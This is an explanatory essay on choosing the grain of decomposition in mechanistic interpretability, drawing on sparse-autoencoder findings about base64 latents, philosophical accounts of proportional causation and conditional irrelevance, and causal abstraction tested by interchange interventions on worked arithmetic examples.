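# Decomposition grain in neural network interpretability: when splitting a unit into smaller parts stops improving the explanation

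## Units, features and the question of grain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually explain a network by dividing it into parts and describing what each part does. A unit is any part that an explanation treats as a single thing, and the grain of the explanation is how finely it divides the network into units. Researchers can nearly always divide a unit further, so they need a way to tell whether another division improves the explanation or only makes it longer.

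An early case involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and two punctuation marks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studied a small language model by fitting dictionaries of different sizes to its internal activity. A dictionary's elements, called latents, are each active on only some inputs. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one was active on apparently every token of base64 text, where a token is a short run of characters that the model processes as one piece. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents were active on roughly the same text. One responded most to letters inside base64 strings, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ASCII, the standard code for plain text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

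The larger dictionary explains something that the smaller one left unexplained in at least one respect. The letter latent and the digit latent raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It merges neighbouring digits, so an 8 followed by a 9 becomes the single token 89, and a digit that stands alone as a token cannot be followed by another digit. Nobody could have learned this about the model's predictions from the single coarse latent. The ASCII latent is harder to judge. Its strongest examples contain stretches that decode to readable characters and those of the other two latents do not, so it picks out a real difference among inputs. But the evidence for it is limited to what activates it, and Bricken and colleagues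 name no prediction that the model makes differently because of it.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers before it. The activations change with the input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed and determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. A neuron is a single position in a layer's list of activations.

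The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and its components take their input from that list and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons, work on each token separately. The model in the base64 case was very small, with one layer of attention and one MLP of 512 neurons.

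If a layer has *n* neurons, its activations on one token are a point in *n*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and a single neuron corresponds to the direction along one axis.

Neurons were an obvious first choice of unit, but they proved disappointing because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in the Anthropic model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), attention heads are no better, and some representations may spread over several layers.

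The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input that researchers suppose the model represents and uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ as the second makes an error only when both features are present. If each is present independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, or once in ten thousand inputs when $p$ is one in a hundred. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with few errors, but only if the decoder is nonlinear. The best linear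 decoder accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions remain orthogonal. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a toy model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour a neuron that responds to both A and B, even though the model has no other neurons across which to spread features.

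### Sparse autoencoders

To find directions that overlap, researchers train a second, smaller network on the activations of the first. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into $m$ latent activations and then rebuilds $x$ from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the encoder and the decoder as

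$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the latent activations from going negative and helps to keep most of them at zero; in the simplest version it replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of directions, with the latent activations as the weights. Training minimises

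$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

to which some versions add an auxiliary term, for instance to revive latents that never fire. The first term penalises errors of reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the latents; Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the latent activations for $S$. Nothing in the loss refers to what people can understand or to what the language model does next. That has an advantage, because the model's outputs remain available as an independent check on the latents.

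The dictionary size $m$ is the number of latents in the SAE, which the researcher fixes before training. For the 512-neuron MLP, it ranged from 512 to 131,072. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers it. Dictionary size and L0 can vary separately, so an SAE can have a hundred thousand latents with only twenty active at a time. Shi and colleagues report evidence that too low an L0 produces latents that mix correlated features, while too high an L0 allows other degenerate mixtures.

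This loss cannot determine the right grain. Sharkey and colleagues consider the extreme case of larger and sparser dictionaries, in which every data point has its own latent. Such a dictionary would reconstruct all its training data with one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing because it would only be a copy of the data.

### Decomposition, description and validation

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. In decomposition, researchers break the network into units. In description, they hypothesise what activates each unit, what its activity leads to, or preferably both. In validation, they test whether the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour. If it doesn't, they revise the description or the decomposition.

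Validation relies heavily on intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and watching what changes downstream. This is easier to do in networks than in brains. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language account of the 2023 work, notes that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, often by setting its activation to zero. When Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent for Arabic script in a short passage, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting a full stop. They also held a latent at a high value while the model wrote, and found that the text fitted their description of the latent.

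Activation patching takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If inserting an activation from the Italian run into the French one changes the answer from Paris to Rome, then the difference between the answers depends on something that activation carries. The experiment does not show how the model arrives at a city at all, since both answers are cities. Such an intervention tests an explanation of a particular contrast. The behaviour or contrast that an explanation is meant to account for is its explanatory target, and a unit that matters for one target may not matter for another.

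Researchers set the grain in the first step, when they choose to study neurons or pick a dictionary size, but they can only judge it in the other two. Suppose a researcher working with the dictionary of 4,096 latents describes the letter latent as "base64". The description fails its test because the latent does not activate on a lone 2 or 7 in the middle of a base64 string. This failure doesn't show whether the researcher should narrow the description to "letters in base64" or group the latent with its neighbours and treat them as a single unit, which the original description fits well enough.

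Ease of description was the main early argument for preferring latents to neurons. In the 2023 study, one of its authors scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The median sample from a latent's range of activity scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported the same advantage over neurons with automated scores. Automated scores have since become somewhat less convincing as evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on SAEs in which part of the weights stayed frozen at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A unit can therefore be easy to describe even if the network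 doesn't use it, so tidier descriptions alone don't justify a finer grain.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" in two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind that separates them. The vehicle of a representation is the internal item that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is the external condition represented, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. Because "feature" is used for both, many researchers now call the elements of a dictionary latents. Keeping "feature" for the content is clearer.

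Going from one base64 latent to three multiplied the vehicles in the researchers' dictionary, but it does not follow that the model represents three properties where people had thought it represented one. The larger SAE may have split a single representation into pieces. The labels need checking too. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats rather than cat-shaped things, and the ASCII latent raises the same kind of question. The researchers' clue to its meaning was the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. A latent for base64-encoded plain text would fire on that token, but so might a latent for a few common letter patterns that happen to come from plain text. Telling these apart would take inputs on which one latent would fire and the other would not.

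### Splitting by constituent and splitting by case

"Dividing a unit" can mean two different operations. A split by constituent replaces a unit with parts that combine to form it. The claim is that $u(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j(x)$, where $u(x)$ is the unit's activity on input $x$ and several of the parts $v_j$ may be active on the same input. A split by case replaces the unit with narrower units, each active on a subset of the inputs that activated the original. On any given input, one of the narrower units typically replaces the original.

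Under superposition, a polysemantic neuron can be split by constituent, because its activity on a token is the sum of the contributions from each active feature's direction. Each of these directions also runs through many other neurons. The direction of the Arabic latent has coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Judging by the reported activations, the base64 split is by case, with the inputs that used to activate the single latent now divided among three.

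The neuron in the one-neuron toy model fires in two cases, A and B, but it has no constituents, because it is either on or off and has the same effect on the output in both cases. Replacing it with an "A unit" and a "B unit" would add a distinction that the model does not make.

A unit can always be split by case. One could divide the original base64 latent into a unit for tokens at odd positions and another for tokens at even positions, and the pair would reconstruct the activations exactly as well as before. Splits by constituent are almost as easy to construct, since any vector can be written as a sum of others in endlessly many ways. Because splits are so easy to construct, evidence for one has to come from a difference in how the network treats the parts, such as the digit latent's weaker support for digits.

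A narrower unit, one that fires on fewer inputs, can still contain more than a broader one. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. The sparsity term in the loss rewards that change. The "blue square" latent is narrower than the "blue" latent but contains more, since it combines "blue" with "square".

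The base64 latents may be like this too. Bricken and colleagues mention the idea that latents for a particular token in a particular context form a family with two coordinates, one for the token and one for the context. "Letter in base64" would then be a compound, and the single latent of the small dictionary would be the simpler item. But they conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a small dictionary merges closely related ones into a coarser summary. The increase in the number of latents, from one to three to many, is consistent with both views. It also doesn't show that any of these dictionaries contains canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and indivisible.

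Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one true decomposition. They observe that in biology, a neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level of description and a mechanism of ion channels at the next, and that which level matters most depends largely on what the researcher wants to explain. Some grains can still be better than others for a given explanatory target. Once that target is fixed, researchers can ask whether replacing a particular unit with its parts gives a better explanation, and by what measure.

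For base64, whether splitting the latent improves the explanation depends on the behavior being explained. A single latent is enough to explain why the model expects more base64 after a run of base64, and using three makes the explanation longer without improving it. But a single latent is too coarse to explain why the model stops expecting digits straight after a lone digit. That explanation needs the split between letters and digits. There is no evidence yet that the ASCII latent improves either explanation.

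The choice of measure matters as much. One common score measures how much of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. In the 2023 study, this was 79 per cent with 4,096 latents and 94.5 per cent with 131,072. The larger dictionary is better by this score, but the score does not penalise the extra 127,000 latents or show whether a gain came from splitting old latents or from adding new ones for things the smaller dictionary had missed.

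## When added detail improves an explanation

Philosophers of science were debating how much detail an explanation should contain long before neural network interpretability existed. Hilary Putnam gave one of the best-known examples in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch high goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could explain this by calculating the paths of all the particles in the peg and the board, or by pointing out that both objects are rigid, that the peg is narrower than the square hole, and that its opposite corners are too far apart for the round one. Putnam thought the second explanation much better because it picks out the facts that matter and works for a peg of any rigid material.

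Putnam wanted to show that explanations of behaviour in mental terms would still hold even if we had a complete physics of the brain. His example of a square peg that won't fit through a round hole makes a good case for leaving detail out, but it gives no rule for how much. Saying only that the peg has a shape leaves out even more detail and doesn't explain why the peg won't fit.

### Proportional causes

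Stephen Yablo proposed in *Mental Causation* (1992) that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough in it to bring the effect about and nothing superfluous. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things of any shade sees a scarlet target and pecks. Both the scarlet and the red look like causes of the peck, but Yablo's rule favours the red.

The definition relies on a pair of terms. Scarlet is a determinate of red, meaning one specific way of being red, and red is a determinable of scarlet. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's two conditions for a property *C* to be proportional to an effect *E*:

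- For any determinable *C\** of *C*, if *C\** had been present without *C*, *E* would not have occurred.
- For any determinate *C′* of *C*, if *C* had been present without *C′*, *E* would still have occurred.

Being scarlet fails the first condition, because the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red. Being coloured fails the second, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a target of another colour. Being red meets both. The first condition therefore excludes causes that are too specific, and the second excludes causes that are too general.

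Woodward works within interventionism, the view that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. By this minimal standard, scarlet causes pecking, since the pigeon stops pecking when the target is changed from scarlet to blue. But the claim omits that crimson and maroon would also have made the pigeon peck. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Among true causal claims about the same effect, researchers should prefer the one that more fully represents what the effect depends on.

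He arrived at this version after Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, found a counterexample to an earlier one. The earlier version required each change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. Franklin-Hall's variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so under the earlier version the variable does as well as "red or not red". She argues that one can construct such a variable for any event. Under the revised version, the scarlet-or-cyan variable does worse than "red or not red" because it carries no information about crimson or green. Similarly, interpretability researchers who test a latent on a single pair of contrasting prompts may find a perfect match between the latent and the output without learning where the boundary lies.

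On this account, too much detail is a less serious fault than too little. Woodward considers a colour variable with a separate value for every shade, and a rule stating which shades lead to pecking. Together they represent what the pecking depends on as fully as "red or not red" does, though with more detail than necessary, so proportionality allows either variable. By the same reasoning, a large dictionary isn't wrong merely because several of its latents have the same effect.

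### Conditional irrelevance

To say when a coarse variable is good enough, Woodward defines conditional irrelevance. Let *X* be the coarse variable, *Y* the finer one and *E* the explanatory target. *Y* is irrelevant to *E* conditional on *X* if:

1. some interventions on *X* change *E*;
2. some interventions on *Y* change *E*; and
3. once an intervention has fixed *X* at a value, further interventions on *Y* that are consistent with that value do not change *E*.

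Suppose that the fine state determines the coarse one, so that $x = g(y)$. Woodward assumes a deterministic system for simplicity, but the third condition is easy to write for probabilities:

$$P(E \mid \operatorname{do}(Y=y)) = P(E \mid \operatorname{do}(Y=y')) \quad \text{whenever } g(y)=g(y').$$

Here "do" marks an intervention. Two fine states that count as the same coarse state must have the same effect on the target.

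The second condition restricts the definition to details that matter when considered alone. The target's shade affects whether the pigeon pecks, since a change from scarlet to blue is a change of shade. But as long as the target is red, its exact shade makes no difference. Splitting the base64 latent into one unit for odd positions and another for even ones would be similar if both units had the same effect on the model's predictions. Each unit would influence the output, but replacing one with the other would leave the output unchanged.

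The third condition is demanding because it covers every fine variation within a coarse value. Philosophers often defend coarse explanations by appealing to multiple realisability, the fact that different fine states can produce the same coarse state. Woodward points out that this is much weaker than the third condition. For example, the molecules of a gas can be arranged in many ways at the same temperature and pressure. Almost none of these arrangements make a difference to what the gas does next, but multiple realisability alone doesn't show that.

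Total cholesterol, an example also used in the Alignment Forum essay *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, shows how the condition can fail. In the textbook version, LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. Exchanging one for the other changes the risk but not the total. Total cholesterol is therefore too coarse to explain heart disease, and the effect of raising it depends on which kind is raised.

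### A hypothetical split into dates and percentages

The same test applies to a latent. In this invented example, a language model writes numbers one digit at a time. A small dictionary has a single latent for numerical tokens, and a larger dictionary replaces it with two, one for numbers in dates and one for numbers in percentages. The coarse latent's activity always equals the sum of the two finer latents' activities. A researcher takes a prompt that ends in the digit 1, with nothing before it to show what kind of number is beginning, sets the latents by hand and records the next-token probabilities.

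| Dates latent | Percentages latent | Coarse latent (sum) | Probability of a digit | Probability of a month name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Suppose the target is "a digit follows". Raising the coarse latent from 0 to 4 increases the probability of a digit from 0.10 to 0.45, which meets the first condition. Raising either finer latent alone has the same effect, which meets the second. With the coarse latent at 4, the probability stays at 0.45 however the researcher divides the activity between dates and percentages. Under these interventions, the split is irrelevant to the target.

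If the target is "a month name follows", the third condition fails. The probability of a month name ranges from 0.01 to 0.20 while the coarse latent stays at 4, so an explanation that mentions only "numerical token" would omit what changes that probability. As with total cholesterol, setting the coarse latent to 4 has no definite effect on month names, because the effect depends on how the researcher sets it.

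A single pair of rows is enough to show that the split matters for month names. The researcher would have to test other activity levels and prompts to show that it doesn't matter for digits, because the condition covers all of them.

The example also assumes a relation between the coarse and fine variables that a real experiment would have to check. Scarlet things are red by definition, but latents from two separately trained dictionaries are not guaranteed to be related in this way. If changing the finer latents also changed the coarse one, the coarse variable would not be held fixed, and the comparison would not test the third condition. Work on causal abstraction deals with how to specify and test such relations between levels.

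The test's result changes with the target, and the choice of target reflects someone's interests. Woodward accepts this dependence and thinks that no theory of explanation can avoid it. But the probabilities in the table don't reflect those interests, so two researchers who agree on the target and the interventions should reach the same verdict about the network, whatever they hoped to find.

Still, the choice of target can largely determine in advance whether a split is relevant. If the target is the model's entire distribution over next tokens, the month names alone are enough to make the split relevant, and few splits that affect the output will be irrelevant. If the target is only whether a digit follows, many more will be irrelevant. Explanatory pluralists, who hold that different aims call for different models, can accept both results.

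### When irrelevance is only approximate

Exact equality should not be expected in a real network. Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment with prompts that end in 7. A 7 that begins a day of the month cannot be followed by another digit, because no month has seventy days, but a 7 that begins a percentage can. A model that has learned this will give a digit a lower probability when the dates latent is active, so the split now matters even for the target "a digit follows". Such cases are not rare, since six of the thirty-one possible days begin with a digit from 4 to 9.

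Woodward allows for weaker forms of irrelevance. The fine details might make no difference for almost all values, as with a gas, where the exceptional arrangements of molecules have a total probability of zero. Or they might make no difference within a range that includes the values most likely to occur. The number latent fits this second form if the explanation covers only numbers that begin with 1. For other numbers, the researcher needs to add an exception or use a finer unit.

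Small differences raise a similar problem. If the three rows with the coarse latent at 4 had given probabilities of 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46 for a digit, most researchers would probably ignore the spread of 0.02, since the total effect is about 0.35. Woodward gives no threshold and concedes that costs and benefits may influence the choice, though he adds that the size and rarity of the neglected factors are facts about the world. Researchers have to state how large a difference they will tolerate and on which inputs. An average over ordinary text could hide a large difference on a few unusual prompts, which would be a problem for someone trying to explain a rare error.

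Even when some finer distinctions improve an explanation, others may not. *Autonomy generalised*, a paper that builds on Woodward's account, argues that a coarse explanation can be partly independent of what lies beneath it, so that once the coarse facts are fixed, some fine details still matter and others don't. Suppose the larger dictionary also had a latent for prices. To explain month names, a researcher would need to separate dates from the rest, but separating prices from percentages might add nothing. Woodward thinks it plausible that neurobiological facts affect behaviour even when the psychological facts are held fixed, and if so, an explanation that uses both will be better than a purely psychological one. So there is no reason to expect a single grain to suit a whole network.

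A network may also have no good coarse units. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who use the term "model chaos" for a world in which modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. Nobody has to do this because, in physics, events at one scale often depend very little on the details of much smaller scales. Whether the same is true of a trained network is an empirical question. If every coarse unit fails the test for some target, Woodward's criterion correctly implies that none of them explains it adequately.

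### Units that cover too much

Franklin-Hall's scarlet and cyan variable was too narrow, but her more difficult objection concerns variables that are too broad. Suppose the pigeon will also peck if someone feeds it, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. A single variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more of the circumstances in which the pigeon pecks than "red or not red" does. If covering more is better, this variable is the better one, but it barely explains why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. Similarly, an ecologist would explain almost nothing by attributing a fall in rabbit numbers to "foxes, floods, hunters, influenza or an earthquake", even though the list covers many possible causes.

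The same problem can arise in a neural network. A researcher could define a unit that is on whenever anything inside the model is making a digit likely, whether for a date, a numbered list or a telephone number. Fixing this unit might well make all the finer ones irrelevant to whether a digit follows. But it would explain the model's digits only by "whatever produces digits". Franklin-Hall compares cases like this to the explanation, mocked by Molière, that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

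Woodward replies by distinguishing variables from the values of a variable. A cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms at once, so these are two values of one variable. But an experimenter can tickle the pigeon or not, whatever the colour of the target, so colour and tickling are distinct variables. A blindfold would stop red targets from causing pecking but leave the effect of tickling intact. A diagram needs separate arrows for the two causes to represent this, so keeping the variables separate gives a fuller account of what the pecking depends on than merging them does.

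A token that is in a date is normally not also in a percentage, but the latents for numbers in dates and numbers in percentages are distinct variables in the network, because a researcher can switch on both at once. Suppose that the dates latent raises the probability of a digit through one attention head and the percentages latent does so through another. Their effects on the output could still be equal, but disabling the first head would remove only the effect of the dates latent. A single number latent could not represent that difference. Equal effects on the output are therefore enough to justify merging the two latents for predicting digits in the intact model, but not for explaining what happens when part of the model is disabled.

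Michael Strevens takes a different approach in *Depth* (2008). He starts with a detailed causal model, which is a set of statements about laws and earlier conditions that together entail the event by following the process that produced it. He then removes statements, or makes them less specific, for as long as the rest still entail the event. Whatever cannot be removed made a difference to the event. If a heavy ball breaks a window, this procedure removes the ball's colour and replaces its exact mass with a range of masses that would also have broken the glass. In the pigeon example, it replaces scarlet with red.

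On its own, this procedure would also produce the broad variables that Franklin-Hall describes, because "a red target or tickling" is less specific than "a red target" and still entails pecking. Strevens therefore adds a requirement of cohesion: the different ways in which the model could be true must involve similar causal processes, forming a connected set with no gaps. Seeing scarlet and seeing crimson can go into the same explanatory factor, but being tickled cannot join them because it involves a dissimilar causal process.

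Cohesion is a plausible restriction, but it needs a measure of causal similarity. Strevens looks to fundamental physics for one, but that is of little use for comparing two computations on the same chip. Researchers could instead ask how far two latents act through the same weights, or whether they produce similar activations in later layers. These measures might give different results, in which case whether a merged unit counts as cohesive would depend on which measure the researchers chose.

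Franklin-Hall doubts that the standard interventionist virtues can solve the problem. Stability does not exclude the broad variable, because one can write the background conditions into it. A variable that includes both red targets and tickling depends on several such conditions, because red targets cause pecking only in the light and tickling does so only if the relevant nerves are intact. Once all the conditions are written in, the variable is on in all the complete circumstances in which the pigeon would peck and off in all the others. Nothing can then disrupt its connection to pecking, but it is even less informative than before. She concludes that interventionists need a further limit on which variables may appear in an explanation. They could require variables to stand for natural properties, or restrict them on practical grounds, for instance to things people can manipulate.

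Others see less need for a new restriction. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that interventionism already accounts for the preference for moderately abstract explanations, because they balance specificity and generality well. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* attributes their value to how informative they are and denies that omitting detail is a virtue in itself. Franklin-Hall later proposed a balance too. In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* (2019), she suggests that the best explanation cites the causes that best combine being abstract with making the event stable.

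In practice, interpretability researchers avoid the worst of these variables because they choose only from the neurons, latents or weight components that some method has supplied. This makes the variables problem more manageable, but the method now selects the candidates, and an SAE selects them for sparse and accurate reconstruction. Researchers can use the criteria to compare the number latent with its two replacements, but not to rule out a better unit that neither dictionary contains.

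### Only relevant details

A parallel debate concerns explanations that describe mechanisms, meaning parts whose organised activity produces some phenomenon. It bears directly on neural networks if Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are right to define mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for causal-mechanistic explanations. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that only relevant details improve an explanation. They reject the view, which critics had attributed to philosophers who favour mechanistic explanations, that adding detail always improves a model. In their account, relevance depends on a contrast between the phenomenon and some specified alternative, and a complete explanation would contain all the factors relevant to that contrast and no others.

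In the hypothetical case, researchers have a reason to distinguish dates from percentages when the contrast is between "a month name follows" and "a per cent sign follows", but not when it is between "a digit follows" and "no digit follows". Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, applies a similar principle to two models of the brain. Blue Brain simulates the cortical column, and SPAUN is meant to explain how a brain performs eight different tasks. If only causally relevant detail belongs in an explanatory model, extra detail alone does not make either model explain more.

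But requiring details to be relevant may not limit how much detail an explanation needs. If a latent is relevant to the target, and the neurons that carry it are relevant to the latent, then the neurons seem relevant to the target too, and so do the weights that drive them. Every step down would then add relevant details. Conditional irrelevance partly solves this problem. If changing the neurons without changing the latent's activity leaves the target unchanged, an explanation of the target can stop at the latent. Explaining why the latent became active is a new target, which does require going further down.

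Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanistic account to deep neural networks and says that practical considerations and the interests of the people involved determine the lowest level of description. That describes what researchers do, but it gives them little help when they disagree about where to stop. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have yet to work out their principles about causes, parts and levels. The criticism about parts also applies to networks, because a rule that admits only relevant parts doesn't determine which divisions of a network produce parts.

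### When the finest account is available

Woodward's defence of coarse explanations relies partly on human limits. Nobody can derive share price movements from particle physics, and he applies his criteria only to explanations that people can produce. Researchers with access to a neural network, however, can write down its whole calculation from input to output, and Woodward says a derivation can count as produced even if nobody can follow it. But he also requires that an explanation let people read off how the target depends on its causes, and a list of billions of weights arguably does not.

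If the full calculation counts as an explanation, Franklin-Hall's complaint that interventionism makes coarse explanations "uniformly impoverished" is stronger for networks than for share prices. Conditional irrelevance still provides a reply, since a coarse explanation can omit details that make no difference to its target. But Woodward claims only that such an explanation is no worse than the finer one.

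For the month names, the criteria favour splitting the number latent, provided that the researcher has correctly related the two dictionaries and set a tolerance for small effects. For the digits, the criteria favour neither option in the range where the two finer latents have the same effect. Preferring the single latent there requires a further principle that penalises extra units, such as description length.

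## How a level of abstraction is chosen and tested

The test on the number latent assumed that the researcher knew how the coarse variable depended on the fine ones. Causal abstraction is a theory of that relation for both single variables and whole systems of them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They aim to define when a simple algorithm that people can follow is a faithful simplification of what a network does.

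### Intervening at two levels

The theory describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the others. In the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, the variables are neurons and the rules come from the weights. In the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, the variables are the quantities the algorithm computes.

An alignment connects the two. It gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons, and a function that turns the group's activations into a value of that variable. Any neurons left over correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Together, these functions form a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. They also determine a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment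 if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state.

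Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging groups of variables, and merging values. They illustrate this with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its three hidden neurons hold the positive part of $x_1 - x_2$, the positive part of $x_2 - x_1$, and the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and the output is half their total. Dropping the third neuron, merging the other two, and reducing the merged variable to two values leaves a simple algorithm that checks whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$ and outputs the larger number.

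Merging values is the formal counterpart of replacing scarlet with red, and it can remove distinctions the algorithm needs. In another of their examples, *X* is 0 or 1 and *Y* is always *X* + 2. Merging 0 and 1 into one value makes the condition fail, because the algorithm no longer determines whether *Y* is 2 or 3.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher thinks it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test this with an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the activations thought to carry *S* from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. This is the same operation as activation patching, except that the researcher uses the proposed algorithm to predict the result.

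Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, *S* is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Putting the source's *S* into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 when the corresponding activations are copied from the source run into the base run. An output of 15 would suggest that the copied activations already encoded the source's total, and an output of 6 would suggest that they encoded nothing the answer depends on.

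An output of 12 still wouldn't show that the activations encode *a* + *b*. Each number in this source is three larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two of them adds six. A less regular source, such as (4, 0, 7), would give a different output for each pair.

| What the copied activations carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 7) |
|---|---|---|
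| *a* + *b* | 12 | 7 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 8 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of base and source inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues work through a complete example using a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source when swapping one intermediate result, and 531,441 when swapping both from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's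 for every combination.

A trained network will rarely do so well, and an average like this can hide rare errors. Beckers and colleagues' earlier definition of approximate abstraction uses the largest discrepancy instead.

### Coarser and finer algorithms

The coarsest algorithm for the adder has no intermediate variable and outputs *a* + *b* + *c*. Any network that adds correctly passes the test for this algorithm, even one that has memorised a table of answers, because the test can change only the input. The algorithm with *S* is more informative because it also predicts the effect of changing values inside the network.

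A finer algorithm might compute *S* by adding the units, carrying a one if necessary, and then adding the tens. In the base (17, 25, 3), the units 7 and 5 add up to 12, so the carry is 1, *S* is 42 and the total is 45. In the source (14, 21, 6), the units add up to 5, so the carry is 0 and *S* is 35. Swapping in the source's *S* should change the base total from 45 to 38. Swapping in only the source's carry should change *S* from 42 to 32 and the total to 35.

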